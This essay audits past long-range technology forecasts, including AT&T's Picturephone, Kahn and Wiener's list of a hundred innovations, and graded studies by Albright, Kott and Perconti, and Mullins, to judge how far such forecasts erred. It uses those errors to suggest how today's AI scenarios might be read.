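# Systematic errors in past technology forecasts and what they imply for AI scenarios

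## What a technology forecast claims and how it can be wrong

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines and methods people will have, when they will have them and how widely these will spread. The National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies* traces the modern discipline to 1945, when a committee under the engineer Theodore von Karman surveyed future military technology for the US Army Air Forces. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, later developed the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Private companies took up forecasting seriously in the 1960s and 1970s.

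A long-range forecast looks ten or more years ahead. Since the 1970s, researchers have audited sets of old long-range forecasts, meaning that they graded them against events under stated rules. People who read old forecasts often get the impression that the forecasters expected too many spectacular machines and too little of the cheap, ordinary, widely owned technology that arrived. If that impression is right, it is a reason to read today's AI forecasts and risk scenarios differently. But it may be wrong, or right only for some kinds of claim.

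### Seven claims

The National Academies define a technology forecast as a prediction of "the invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. Forecasters often also predict what the technology will cost, what people will do with it and how it will change society. The terms "capability" and "adoption" help to distinguish these predictions. Capability is what a technology can do at its best, whatever its price or number of users. Adoption, which economists also call diffusion, is how widely and intensively people use it.

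Any of these claims can be wrong while the others are right. In the late 1970s, technical experts expected electronic mail to beat the fax machine comfortably because it needs far fewer bits to send a page of text. They were right about the number of bits, but fax spread faster. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, suspects that incompatible standards and the difficulty of training operators were major reasons.

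Many well-known forecasts leave out most of what a forecast could claim. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations as very likely by 2000, but they seldom gave a price or number of users, so nobody can grade most of the forecasts on either.

### The Picturephone

AT&T, which then ran most of the American telephone system, made nearly every kind of claim about its Picturephone, a desk telephone with a camera and a small screen. Two-way video telephony was already known to be possible. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, had shown it to the press on April 9, 1930, according to the foreword to *The Picturephone System* (1971).

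The company got the launch date right too. Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, a special magazine issue of May and June 1969, put the start of commercial service in mid-1970, and service began in Pittsburgh that July. This was an easy forecast because it looked one year ahead and the company controlled the launch. The same issue promised about 250 lines, redrawn 30 times a second on a screen of 5.5 by 5 inches, with a picture equal to that of a typical home television. AT&T delivered the 250 lines, but the comparison with television was overstated. *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, a retrospective article in Invention & Technology, puts the picture at about half the lines of ordinary television and adds that voice and image were shakily synchronised.

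AT&T was vaguer about price. Bell Labs wrote of a constant search for ways to make the service cheaper but gave no figure. The closest thing to a price forecast is an AT&T statement, quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *The Picturephone Mod II*, that there might be a million sets in use and a billion-dollar business by 1980. If the billion means yearly revenue, that is $1,000 per set per year, or about $83 a month. The charge in 1970 was $160 a month, plus extra minutes, so on that reading the forecast implied that revenue per set would fall to roughly half the launch price.

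AT&T soon tried a price close to that. Utley's *The Perils Of Market Research* quotes a March 1972 speech by Julius Molnar, the executive vice president of Bell Labs, on the sales campaign in Chicago. Even with a 50% discount, the campaign had found only 46 customers, with 166 sets in service and another 128 on order. Halving the price did not attract many customers, but a temporary discount is not the same as a cheap technology, and a video telephone is of little use when hardly anyone else has one.

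Forecasts of Picturephone adoption were too high by a factor of hundreds. Invention & Technology reports that AT&T officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. According to Historic Pittsburgh, an archive that relies on AT&T's records for these figures, the service started with 38 sets at eight companies in the city and fell to five sets by 1974, with several hundred nationwide. In Chicago, the larger market, the number peaked at 453 in early 1973. AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationwide that year.

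Before launching the Picturephone, AT&T ran a trial at Westinghouse, a large manufacturer, which had 41 sets in its Pittsburgh and New York offices during 1969. Bell Labs reported that users were enthusiastic. Elton reviewed 25 years of such trials and found that even a successful one does not predict that a service will spread. Elton also notes that the usual ways of estimating demand from the growth of earlier products assume the new product will succeed, so they yield only an upper limit. It is harder to predict whether there will be any significant demand at all.

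Bell Labs expected executives of large corporations to use the Picturephone first and homes to follow gradually. Molnar went much further in the 1969 issue, predicting that the Picturephone would displace the existing means of communication before the end of the century. People would make fewer trips to shop or do business, dense cities would become less necessary, and one could hope that traffic jams would stop growing. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes predictions that communication will reduce travel as consistently wrong for about two centuries, because the two tend to grow together.

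AT&T expected too much of the Picturephone, but video calling eventually became common. Elton distinguishes a particular product, here the Picturephone, from its class, video telephony, and notes that the product is much more likely to fail than the class. In 1992, when AT&T was about to sell a new videophone for $1,499, Ackerman, Chen and colleagues asked fifteen computing and telecommunications specialists what a videophone would cost in 2002 (*The Videophone*, 1992). The median answer was $500. Video calling instead spread through software that costs nothing extra on a phone or computer people already own. By the Picturephone's fiftieth anniversary in 2020, it had been gone for decades, and millions of people were making video calls by smartphone every day (TechSpot, *Watch the world's first video conferencing call*, 2020).

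Sceptics misjudged video calling too. After another videophone flopped in 2000, Invention & Technology concluded that live video calls would remain a niche product at best.

Why the original failed is still debatable. Historic Pittsburgh attributes the decline in that city to high costs, while Invention & Technology argues that most people do not want to see, or be seen by, the person they are talking to. Noll, in *Anatomy of a failure*, called the technology an impressive success and the service a market failure. A reply, *Prospects for video telephony*, argued that Noll had overstated the case against video telephony, and it expected routine social calls to be the main use at home. Later events support the reply, at least on whether people want to see each other. But free software on phones people already own removes both the price and the shortage of people to call, so its success cannot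 show which of these two obstacles mattered more in 1970.

### Four suspected patterns

The idea that forecasting errors lean in a regular direction is old. The best-known version, called Amara's law after Roy Amara, a cofounder of the Institute for the Future, is that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. The roboticist Rodney Brooks illustrates it with GPS in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). The US military began launching the satellites in 1978 to deliver munitions precisely, nearly cancelled the programme several times in the 1980s, and first used it for its intended purpose in 1991. GPS now helps synchronise the American power grid, guides the planting of seed and tracks runners' routes.

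The law is weak as a hypothesis because it sets no length for the short run or the long run, so almost any disappointment followed by a success will fit it. Brooks used it in 2017 to argue that people were again overestimating AI in the short term, but AI systems then improved much faster than his argument suggested.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke offered a different diagnosis. He described two ways in which forecasters expect too little. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but refuses to accept the conclusion they lead to. The astronomer Simon Newcomb, for example, argued against practical flying machines shortly before the Wright brothers flew. In a failure of imagination, the decisive facts are still undiscovered, and the forecaster leaves no room for them. Clarke's account therefore supports the idea that forecasters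 miss unfamiliar uses, but not the idea that they expect too much capability.

Put as hypotheses that an audit could reject, the four suspected patterns are these:

1. Forecasters overpredict dramatic capabilities. It would count against this if predicted capabilities mostly arrived on time or early, or if important ones arrived that forecasters had placed decades away or called impossible.
2. Forecasters underpredict adoption. The contrary result is a record in which the number of users usually falls short of the forecast, as it did for the Picturephone.
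3. Forecasters underpredict cheapness. Prices that mostly end up above the forecast, after allowing for inflation and quality, would contradict this.
4. Forecasters underpredict everyday uses. This fails if the old forecasts had already named what people now mainly do with the technology.

The hypothesis about everyday uses is the hardest to test fairly, because with hindsight anyone can find some use of GPS that nobody foresaw. A fair grader would list today's main uses, by some measure such as hours of use or money spent, before reading the old forecasts.

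An author who picks examples can argue that forecasts overestimate the adoption of technology or that they underestimate it, which is why audits try to grade whole lists of forecasts. In the autumn of 1971, while AT&T was still expecting a million Picturephones, a marketing study it had commissioned found no market for mobile phones at any price, according to Utley. AT&T thus produced a famous overestimate of adoption and a famous underestimate within a few years. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* accepts the general impression that forecasts are far too optimistic, but it also lists railways, cars, computers and mobile phones as technologies whose spread surprised people.

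### Forecasts, scenarios and dates

A scenario is a connected story of how events could unfold, which its writer may or may not present as the most likely course. The National Academies count scenarios as a forecasting method, alongside expert judgement, trend extrapolation and models, so in practice the distinction between "scenario" and "forecast" is often unclear.

Ackerman and colleagues, five students on a graduate course, made both a forecast and conditional statements about the videophone. The forecast came from their survey, which asked what share of American households would own one by 2002. The median answer was 1%. Separately, they wrote four scenarios, ranging from commercial failure to wide use, and rated the likely effects of each. In three of the four, they gave lower energy use five out of five for likelihood ("very likely"), because calls would replace travel. Each rating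 assumed that its scenario had come about, so it did not mean that energy use was very likely to be lower in 2002.

The same survey shows why it matters which average a panel reports. The mean answer for households was 6%, six times the median, because a few respondents gave high figures and one allowed for as much as 70%. A few extreme answers barely move the median, which is the middle answer.

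A single forecaster's date can also be either the most likely year or the median year. Suppose someone gives a new machine a 10% chance of arriving in 2031, 20% in 2032, 15% in 2033 and 10% in 2034, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2032, but the median is 2034, the first year by which the total chance passes 50%. The forecaster can consistently name 2032 as the most likely year and think the machine will probably not have arrived by the end of it. Scenario writers often need one definite date and choose the most likely one. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, did this, although its authors' median dates were somewhat later. An auditor who treats such a date as a median will overstate the forecast's error.

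### Measuring the error

When forecasters attach probabilities to their claims, an auditor can check their calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches the results. Of twenty claims given a 90% chance, about eighteen should come true. If only twelve do, the forecaster was overconfident. The check requires a fair number of claims, because one failure at 90% is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

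Forecasters may get good results without insight, so auditors compare them with a baseline, a simple method such as extending a trend. For the Picturephone, the simplest baseline is to assume no change from the 38 sets at launch. That would have missed the 1975 total by a few hundred sets, while AT&T's forecast of 100,000 missed by more than 99,000. The same baseline would have been far off for mobile phones, so the comparison is informative only across many forecasts, with the baseline chosen beforehand.

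The usual measure of error for dates is the signed timing error, which is the year an event happened minus the year forecast. A machine forecast for 1990 that arrives in 1998 has an error of +8, where the plus sign means the forecast was too early. Deciding what counts as the event is often harder. In 1968 AT&T's chairman expected the Picturephone to be in "very considerable use within less than ten years", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Face-to-Face Telephones on the Way (New York Times, 1968)*. The Picturephone itself never reached that level of use. If any kind of video calling counts, and its daily use by millions in 2020 meets the forecast, the error is at most +42 years from the 1978 deadline, and less if use became considerable before 2020.

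A forecast is realised once its event has happened, even if it happened late. Only realised forecasts have a signed timing error, so the average error leaves out forecasts whose events have not yet happened. This makes the timing of a list of forecasts look more accurate than it was.

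## Expert panels that graded lists of predicted inventions

The simplest way to audit technology forecasts is to take a list of inventions predicted for a given year and, once that year has passed, ask experts which of them exist. Several people have done this with Kahn and Wiener's list of a hundred innovations. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had worked at RAND and in 1961 cofounded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation where Wiener was on the staff. They published the list in their book *The Year 2000* and nearly the same list in the journal Daedalus, in *The Next Thirty-Three Years* (Kahn and Wiener, 1967).

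The entries range from business computers to programmed dreams and artificial moons that would light large areas at night. Kahn and Wiener wanted each one to be a significant change by itself. They chose some because they were spectacular, some because everyone would use them, and some, such as convenient artificial kidneys, because they would matter greatly to a few people. They added the last fifty partly because they found them interesting. A list chosen this way will contain a larger number of dramatic machines than a list of the most likely inventions would, so its failed predictions will also be more dramatic.

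### Eight judges and a five-point scale

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade the hundred entries independently. The fullest public account of the grading is *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* by Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It gives the scale as follows.

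1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that has come true.
2. "Okay": a good prediction that has come true.
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen.
4. "Oops": just wrong.
5. "What?": short for "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged each forecast's eight grades and counted the forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% met this standard. The four best-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication for homes and businesses, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to home receivers, and multiple applications of lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for months or years, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence, and human hibernation for hours or days.

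The pass mark is strict enough that a single judge can fail an entry. If seven judges give it 2, meaning they think the innovation arrived, and the eighth gives it 3, the average is 2.125 and the entry fails. But an entry with four 1s and four 3s averages exactly 2 and passes, although half the panel thinks the innovation hasn't happened. The scale mixes whether something exists with how clever it was to predict it. Muehlhauser points out that averaging ranks like these is technically improper, but guesses that it doesn't affect the overall result much.

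### Other judges, same list

Andy Hines, who coordinates the University of Houston's graduate programme in foresight, was surprised by Albright's low figure and regraded the whole list. Hines tried to be tough and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century. This was close to the panel's 45%, although Hines had already read Albright's result and knew Albright as a former colleague. Hines judged another 25% to be close, and counting those would raise the score to 74%. Whether near misses count therefore affects this list's score far more than who graded it.

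Muehlhauser reports that Albright's judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, which the panel's overall figure doesn't show. They agreed most on plainly worded entries, such as the one about satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", which could cover almost any new exercise machine. In 2018 Mullins, whom Muehlhauser's organisation had commissioned to study long-range forecasts, gave the same book a lower score than Albright's panel did.

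In *The future is not what it used to be*, the economist John Kay read the Daedalus version in the late 1990s and gave Kahn and Wiener credit for much of electronics but very little else. Kay counted nuclear power among the failures because most electricity still came from fossil fuels. But a literal grader would pass the entry, because it predicted only "Widespread use of nuclear reactors for power", and in 2000 more than 400 reactors supplied about a sixth of the world's electricity.

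Kay also wrote that Kahn and Wiener had not anticipated miniaturisation or computers cheap enough for people to own. They expected homes to rent time on shared computers, which fits Kay's criticism. However, they also listed home computers that would "run" the household and communicate with the outside world, and personal electronic equipment for computing. Their list covered both possibilities, so a grader can find either a hit or a miss depending on which entry comes to mind.

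A few of the forecasts Kay graded as failures have since come true. Kahn and Wiener predicted "relatively effective appetite and weight control", and American regulators approved the drug semaglutide for weight loss in 2021. If that approval counts as fulfilling the forecast, the forecast's signed timing error is about +21 years from the 2000 deadline. Kahn and Wiener also predicted recoverable boosters for economical space launches, and SpaceX first reused an orbital rocket booster in 2017. Checking only what existed in 2000 gives these two forecasts the same result as the forecast of programmed dreams.

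### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

A hit rate of 45% is good calibration if Kahn and Wiener thought their entries had about an even chance, but terrible if they were nearly certain. Muehlhauser tried to infer how confident they were from the wording of the book.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for every entry "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and added that they would probably agree with about 90 to 95% of these estimates. If they meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the hundred innovations to arrive, they were about twice as optimistic as they should have been, which is much worse than ordinary overconfidence. Muehlhauser cites a review of calibration studies in which untrained people answering fairly hard general knowledge questions were right 70 to 80% of the time when they claimed 90% confidence.

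Kahn and Wiener may instead have agreed only that 90 to 95 of the entries had "a great likelihood", which Muehlhauser suggests could mean anything from 65% to 90%. Ninety entries with a 65% chance each should produce about 59 successes, and 95 entries with a 90% chance each should produce about 86. Kahn and Wiener would still have been overconfident by the panel's grades, but less so.

Muehlhauser finds it hard to imagine that anyone expected nearly all of such a radical list to come true, but he still leans towards the first reading because of a second list in the book. The second list has 25 innovations that Kahn and Wiener called "substantially less likely" and described as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Even money means odds of 1 to 1, so a factor of five either way gives odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If everything on the main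 list was more likely than everything on the second, every entry on the main list must have had a chance above 83%.

This inference assumes that the two lists' probability ranges don't overlap. Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that a typical entry on the second list was much less likely than a typical entry on the first. In that case, some entries on the first list could have had a 70% chance, and the 83% minimum would no longer hold.

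The Daedalus paper gives some support to Muehlhauser's conclusion. In it, Kahn and Wiener introduced the hundred entries as areas in which innovation "will almost certainly occur", but headed the list with the word "Likely". In the book, the heading is "very likely", and the text before it calls innovation in these areas "probable". In *The Shape of Tomorrow*, a Time magazine reviewer took the weaker meaning and described the innovations as things Kahn and Wiener "find probable". They do not seem to have had one exact probability in mind.

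The panel's 45% is too low even if the text claimed only that the predictions were "probable", since that should mean a chance of more than 50%. Hines's lenient grading gives 74%, which would fit a claim of 65 to 90% quite well. The case for extreme overconfidence therefore depends on both reading the text as a strong claim and grading the outcomes strictly. I think some overconfidence is likely, and that confidence twice as high as the success rate is possible but unproven.

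Another reason for caution is that these forecasts were not independent. Hibernation appears twice, several entries depend on cheap nuclear technology, and more than a dozen depend on computers, so one wrong assumption can make several entries fail together. Fewer than 80 successes would be very rare among a hundred independent forecasts that each had a 90% chance, but less rare among forecasts linked in this way.

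Muehlhauser raises a more basic doubt about whether the book contains forecasts at all. Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict "any particular aspect of the future" and warned that even the most probable of their scenarios might be quite improbable. Muehlhauser applies these disclaimers to the broad scenarios that fill most of the book and treats the list of inventions as real predictions. That seems reasonable, because Kahn and Wiener attached betting odds to the second list.

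Muehlhauser (2019) concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that audits of this kind teach little, mainly because old forecasts are vague, seldom come with probabilities and lack a baseline. The missing baseline is a serious problem for Kahn and Wiener's list, because nobody in 1967 asked a group of educated people to rate the same hundred entries. Without such a poll, we can't tell whether 45% shows skill or whether predictions such as the pervasive use of computers in business were already obvious to anyone who read a newspaper.

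### Computing against everything else

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. Bell Labs' abstract of *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) lists them as infrastructure and transportation, health and humans, materials, defence, computers and communication, aerospace, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, and lifestyle. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with about 50% or less in every other field.

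Computing therefore raises the overall score. If 20 of the 100 entries were about computing and 16 of those were right, the other 80 would account for 29 of the 45 successes, a rate of 36%.

Albright attributes the gap to trends that people could already see in 1967. Computing and communication equipment had been getting more capable and cheaper for some time. More capable equipment makes more complex applications possible. Cheaper equipment lets more people learn the technology and contribute to it, which lowers the cost of further innovation and keeps the trend going. A forecaster who extended the trend could see that some application would become affordable without knowing who would invent it. Albright advises looking for other technologies with similar trends.

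Falling costs are a plausible explanation for the success of the computing predictions, but Albright arrived at it after seeing which field had done best, and a single list isn't enough to test it. Records of prices over time are a better test. The computing entries may instead have scored well because they were worded in a way that made them easier to fulfil. "Pervasive business use of computers" describes the growth of something that many firms already had, whereas human hibernation required a discovery in biology.

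A second audit shows that the gap isn't limited to Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. Forecasts about gathering and processing information, including sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, had an average accuracy of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for physical technologies such as guns, missiles, armour and vehicles. Accuracy was highest for sensing, at 0.95, and lowest for weapons fired at targets in direct view, at 0.50.

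Part of that worst score was unavoidable. The category has only nine forecasts, and at most seven could have come true because two pairs contradict each other. In one pair, a forecaster expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, while another expected no such guns on ground or air platforms. The other pair has a similar conflict about lasers.

Kott and Perconti also tested whether the difference between informational and physical forecasts could be due to chance. When they counted a forecast as valid if it was at least half true, 36 of 38 informational forecasts passed, against 30 of 43 physical ones. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would arise about 4 times in 1,000. When they required more than half, the counts fell to 32 and 27, and the probability rose to about 35 in 1,000. The difference remains under the stricter rule, but the evidence for it is weaker.

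### How the military forecasts reached 0.76

The average accuracy of all 81 military forecasts was 0.76, which can't be compared directly with the 45% for Kahn and Wiener because the two figures measure different things.

Kott and Perconti took their forecasts from five sources, one of which was a military adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They left out statements too vague to grade and rewrote conditional ones as plain predictions. Ten senior Army scientists then graded the forecasts in the fields they knew, so each forecast got four to ten grades. When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the most knowledgeable experts.

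Graders scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). In between, they could give about a quarter (somewhat true), a half, or about three quarters (mostly true). The overall score depends on how one counts these partial grades.

| Rule for success | Forecasts that pass | Share of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely true | 56 to 59 | 69–73% |
| More than half true | 59 | 73% |
| Average, with partial credit | – | 76% |
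| At least half true | 66 | 81% |
| Promising direction of research | at least 72 | 89% |

The first row follows from the other figures. Only ten forecasts got a grade between 0 and 1, and seven of these got exactly one half, so at most three of the 59 forecasts graded above one half were less than entirely true. Partial credit adds only three to seven points to the strictest score, so it cannot explain why these forecasts did so much better than Kahn and Wiener's.

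The last row raises the score much more, because it drops the requirement that the system exist. A forecast passes if researchers have made significant advances in the area and are still working on it. Human hibernation might pass too, since laboratories still study it for medicine and spaceflight. This is a poor measure of whether someone foresaw the technology of 2020, though it may be useful to a research manager deciding what to fund.

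Even the stricter rows have a low threshold, counting a system as existing if someone, anywhere in the world, had built it and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or put it into operation experimentally. Kott and Perconti had a good reason to measure capability and leave out adoption. Armies often don't buy a weapon in quantity until they need it, so the number in service depends on politics as well as technology. But by the same rule, AT&T's Picturephone would have been a complete success, even though few customers adopted it.

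The forecasts also differed in difficulty. Many of the military ones were modest, for example that computers would be widely used on the battlefield or that a mortar round would be precision guided. Kahn and Wiener, by contrast, had tried to exclude minor improvements. Neither list has a baseline, so the military forecasters' higher score is not evidence that they had more skill.

### Experts and the effects of inventions

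Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it. These results give little support to the idea that Kahn and Wiener's misses came from covering more fields than anyone could be expert in, among them hibernation, missile defence and tropical agriculture.

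Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. This standard is generous because it counts unfinished changes, and the earliest predictions had had more than eighty years to come true. The result roughly matches the 45% for 1967, despite the different period and method.

If forecasters generally expect too much change, the first suspected pattern, then predictions of no change should be right more often than predictions of change. Wise found no significant difference between the two. This is only moderate evidence against a general bias towards dramatic change, because people tend to predict "no change" in uncertain cases where others expect a breakthrough, and rarely where it is obvious that things will stay the same.

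Wise also found that forecasts of a technology's social effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. AT&T later made the same error when it hoped video calls would reduce traffic. *Futurism's Track Record*, a forum post based on wide reading of old predictions, suggests that futurists judge feasibility fairly well, tend to expect technologies too soon, and show little ability to foresee long-term social consequences. This judgement is informal, but Wise's count supports the part about social consequences.

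### Sorting the misses

Kahn and Wiener's failed predictions most clearly support the first pattern, that forecasters expect too much dramatic capability. Two of their four worst predictions were about hibernation. Kay also lists programmed dreams, undersea colonies, personal flying platforms and interplanetary travel, none of which had arrived by the late 1990s. These failures were almost all outside computing, where Kay thinks a forecaster extending past trends would have expected too little.

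In some of the most spectacular misses, forecasters were right about what engineers could build but overestimated how much of it people would want or accept. Kahn and Wiener listed nuclear explosives for digging and mining. The United States had already tested nuclear excavation in 1962, blasting a huge crater in the Nevada desert, but the method never came into regular commercial use. Similarly, the supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers from 1976, but airlines flew only fourteen of them.

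In these cases the forecasters expected too much adoption, contrary to the second pattern, in which forecasters expect too little. Kahn and Wiener also expected widespread use of improved fluid amplifiers, which do the work of electronic circuits with jets of liquid or gas, but these remained a niche product. They also expected automated grocery stores, which Kay considered technically feasible but unwanted. The main example of underestimated adoption is the mobile phone. It appears only as an afterthought in the entry on pagers, "perhaps even two-way pocket phones", but mobile phones were everywhere by the time Kay was writing.

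Fourteen entries on Kahn and Wiener's list describe something as cheap, inexpensive, low-cost or economical. Those in electronics did well, including cheap video recording and cheap communication, but several others did badly, including missile defence and travel that needed no roads. Kahn and Wiener expected prices to fall in many fields, and outside electronics they were often too optimistic, which is the opposite of the third pattern.

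The forecasters gave an actual price only twice: less than $20 for a small battery-operated television and less than one cent a page for black-and-white copying. Those limits are about $100 and five cents in 2000 dollars, so a grader who forgot to adjust for inflation would apply a much stricter test than the forecasters set.

The evidence for the fourth pattern, that forecasters miss everyday uses, is mixed. Kahn and Wiener listed home education by computer, news and library material delivered over a wire, instant mail, and computer help with translation and medical diagnosis. They also suggested that a computer might serve, to some degree, as "a general intellectual collaborator". These are ordinary uses today. But their computing entries don't mention games, and most concern work, study, administration or running a household.

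It's risky to conclude much from that omission. A grader with a list of a hundred inventions can count how many came true, but not how many of the important developments were on the list. Suppose a historian independently chose the fifty technologies and uses that mattered most in 2000, and found thirty of them in Kahn and Wiener. Their coverage would be 60%, which measures something different from the panel's 45%. Leaving an important use off the list doesn't lower the panel's score.

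The same limitation hides forecasts that were too low. "Pervasive business use of computers" counts as correct whether the forecasters imagined one terminal per office or a computer on every desk, and "inexpensive" communication counts as correct however far the price falls. Because overpredictions are graded as misses but underpredictions are often graded as hits, lists of inventions can supply evidence for the first pattern much more easily than for the other three.

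Kott and Perconti acknowledge the same gap in their own audit, which did not count technologies that arrived but that nobody had forecast. They consider missing a technology as serious as making a false prediction, because a country that fails to foresee a weapon may first encounter it in an enemy's hands.

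## Statistical studies of hundreds of forecasts

Comparing forecasting methods requires forecasts from many documents, graded under the same rules. The consulting firm Bryce Space and Technology, formerly the Tauri Group, has done three studies of this kind. In 2011 it analysed 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, and Fye and colleagues published the results in 2013. Carie Mullins, an engineer at the firm, reported on an expanded study in 2012. The analysts recorded each forecast's method and predicted date, then looked for evidence of whether and when the event had happened. They found that forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were less accurate than shorter ones, and that forecasts based on quantitative data were more accurate than the rest.

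Muehlhauser commissioned a third study from the same firm to find out whether long-range forecasting is feasible at all. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers only forecasts of ten years or more, on population, economics, energy, natural resources and the environment as well as technology. It includes notes on how the analysts graded each forecast.

### From 769 forecasts to 435

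Muehlhauser chose 17 documents from 1964 to 2000 whose authors seemed careful and wanted to say which events were likely. They include *The Limits to Growth*, Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000*, two NASA studies and several United Nations projections. One only cited other people's forecasts, so Mullins used the other 16.

The analysts extracted 769 forecasts and rejected eight, mostly for vagueness. They established what had happened for 435 of the remaining 761. For the others, they ran out of time or could not find good enough evidence. More than 40% of the usable forecasts therefore have no grade, and nobody knows whether they would have scored better or worse than the graded ones.

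To treat vague wording consistently, the analysts used fixed definitions. "Several" meant four to ten, and a "substantial" change meant more than 30%. "Will", "should", "likely" and "probably" all counted as a prediction that the event would happen, while "may" and "could" disqualified a statement. Even so, they reported that 41% of the graded forecasts needed at least a moderate amount of interpretation.

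A forecast counted as a success if its event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 about 2000 has a length of ten years, so the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. A forecast made in 1967 about 2000 could be off by about ten years either way. If the forecaster gave a range of years, the event had to fall inside it.

The table shows the results by forecasting method. A negative timing error means events came sooner than predicted. Mullins left twelve extreme cases out of the timing figures.

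| Method | Successes | Success rate | Events with a timing error | Average timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 38 of 80 | 48% | 52 | +0.6 |
| Qualitative trends | 15 of 37 | 41% | 25 | −0.4 |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% | 63 | −1.4 |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 | 30% | 64 | −0.8 |
| Expert opinion | 10 of 61 | 16% | 19 | −6.3 |
| Analysis of other sources | 1 of 8 | 13% | 6 | −0.5 |
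| Several methods together | 7 of 7 | 100% | 7 | +0.9 |

About a third of the forecasts succeeded, though some of Mullins's tables add up to 152 successes and others to 147. The success rate was 41% for population, 40% for natural resources, 37% for technology, 31% for energy, 30% for the environment and 18% for the economy.

*The Year 2000* scored 12 out of 32, or 38%. This score is not directly comparable with the 45% that Albright's panel gave the book's list of inventions, because Mullins also graded forecasts of population and household income, and required events to happen at about the predicted time.

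### True forecasts that failed

Mullins read nearly every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about the year named, but many forecasters meant only that it would be true in that year. In the notes to Open Philanthropy's article on long-range forecasting, Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1975 NASA forecast about the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the analysts marked the forecast wrong by 13 years.

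Some false forecasts also counted as successes under the rule. In 1979, a team at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, predicted that Canada would produce 2% of the world's output in 2000. Canada's share dipped just below 2% in 1995 and was above it again by 2000. Mullins counted the forecast as a success because 1995 was close enough to 2000.

The 30% rule most visibly lowered the score of forecasts from 1964. For their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer of RAND used the Delphi method to ask 82 experts about the future, then described the worlds of 1984 and 2000 that the answers suggested. They wrote that in 1984 a universal satellite relay system would improve communication around the world. Satellites provided global coverage from 1969, and still did in 1984, but the forecast counted as a failure because the rule required the event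 to happen between 1978 and 1990. Mullins's notes describe at least six of the RAND study's failures as fully realised. Counting those six as correct would raise the success rate for expert opinion from 16% to 26%.

Mullins also concluded that forecasts of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years were about equally accurate, with success rates of 34%, 33% and 36%. But the margin allowed for a success grows with the length of the forecast, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year one, so the long forecasts may have missed by more years than the short ones.

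### Methods or documents?

Mullins found that quantitative trends did significantly better than either expert opinion or scenarios and gaming, but not significantly better than models or qualitative trends. A gap as wide as 48% to 16% would almost never arise by chance. But each document in the sample used mainly one method and covered its own subjects, so differences between the documents or their subjects may explain most of the gap.

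The 48% comes mostly from three documents. A NASA study of how spacecraft would gather and handle information got 19 of 28 forecasts right. The other two, on urban population and agriculture, got a combined 19 of 50 right, or 38%, the same rate as models. Trend extrapolation therefore did best in information technology, where Albright's panel and Kott and Perconti also found forecasts unusually accurate.

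The low score for expert opinion depends even more heavily on one document, Gordon and Helmer's study, which supplied 60 of the 61 forecasts. Many of these were about space travel and weapons. Their panel forecast different things from NASA's analysts, who extrapolated trends and were not asked, for example, when people would land on Mars. The comparison therefore cannot show that experts would have done better by drawing trend lines.

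Some of the difference between fields has a similar cause. The OECD study *Facing the Future* contributed a set of forecasts of each region's share of world output in 2000. It gave the Soviet Union and its allies 16 to 20%, but those countries produced about 2%. Because shares have to add up to 100%, greatly overestimating one region's share made the forecasts for others too low, so a single misjudgement produced several failed economic forecasts. *Facing the Future* also presented itself as a way to imagine different futures, "not as a forecasting exercise".

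The seven forecasts made with several methods all succeeded, and all came from one 1983 study of American farming. One was that crop farmers would use more plant growth regulators. Any increase in use would have fulfilled it, so it was much easier to get right than a forecast of a region's share of world output.

### Forecasts that never come true

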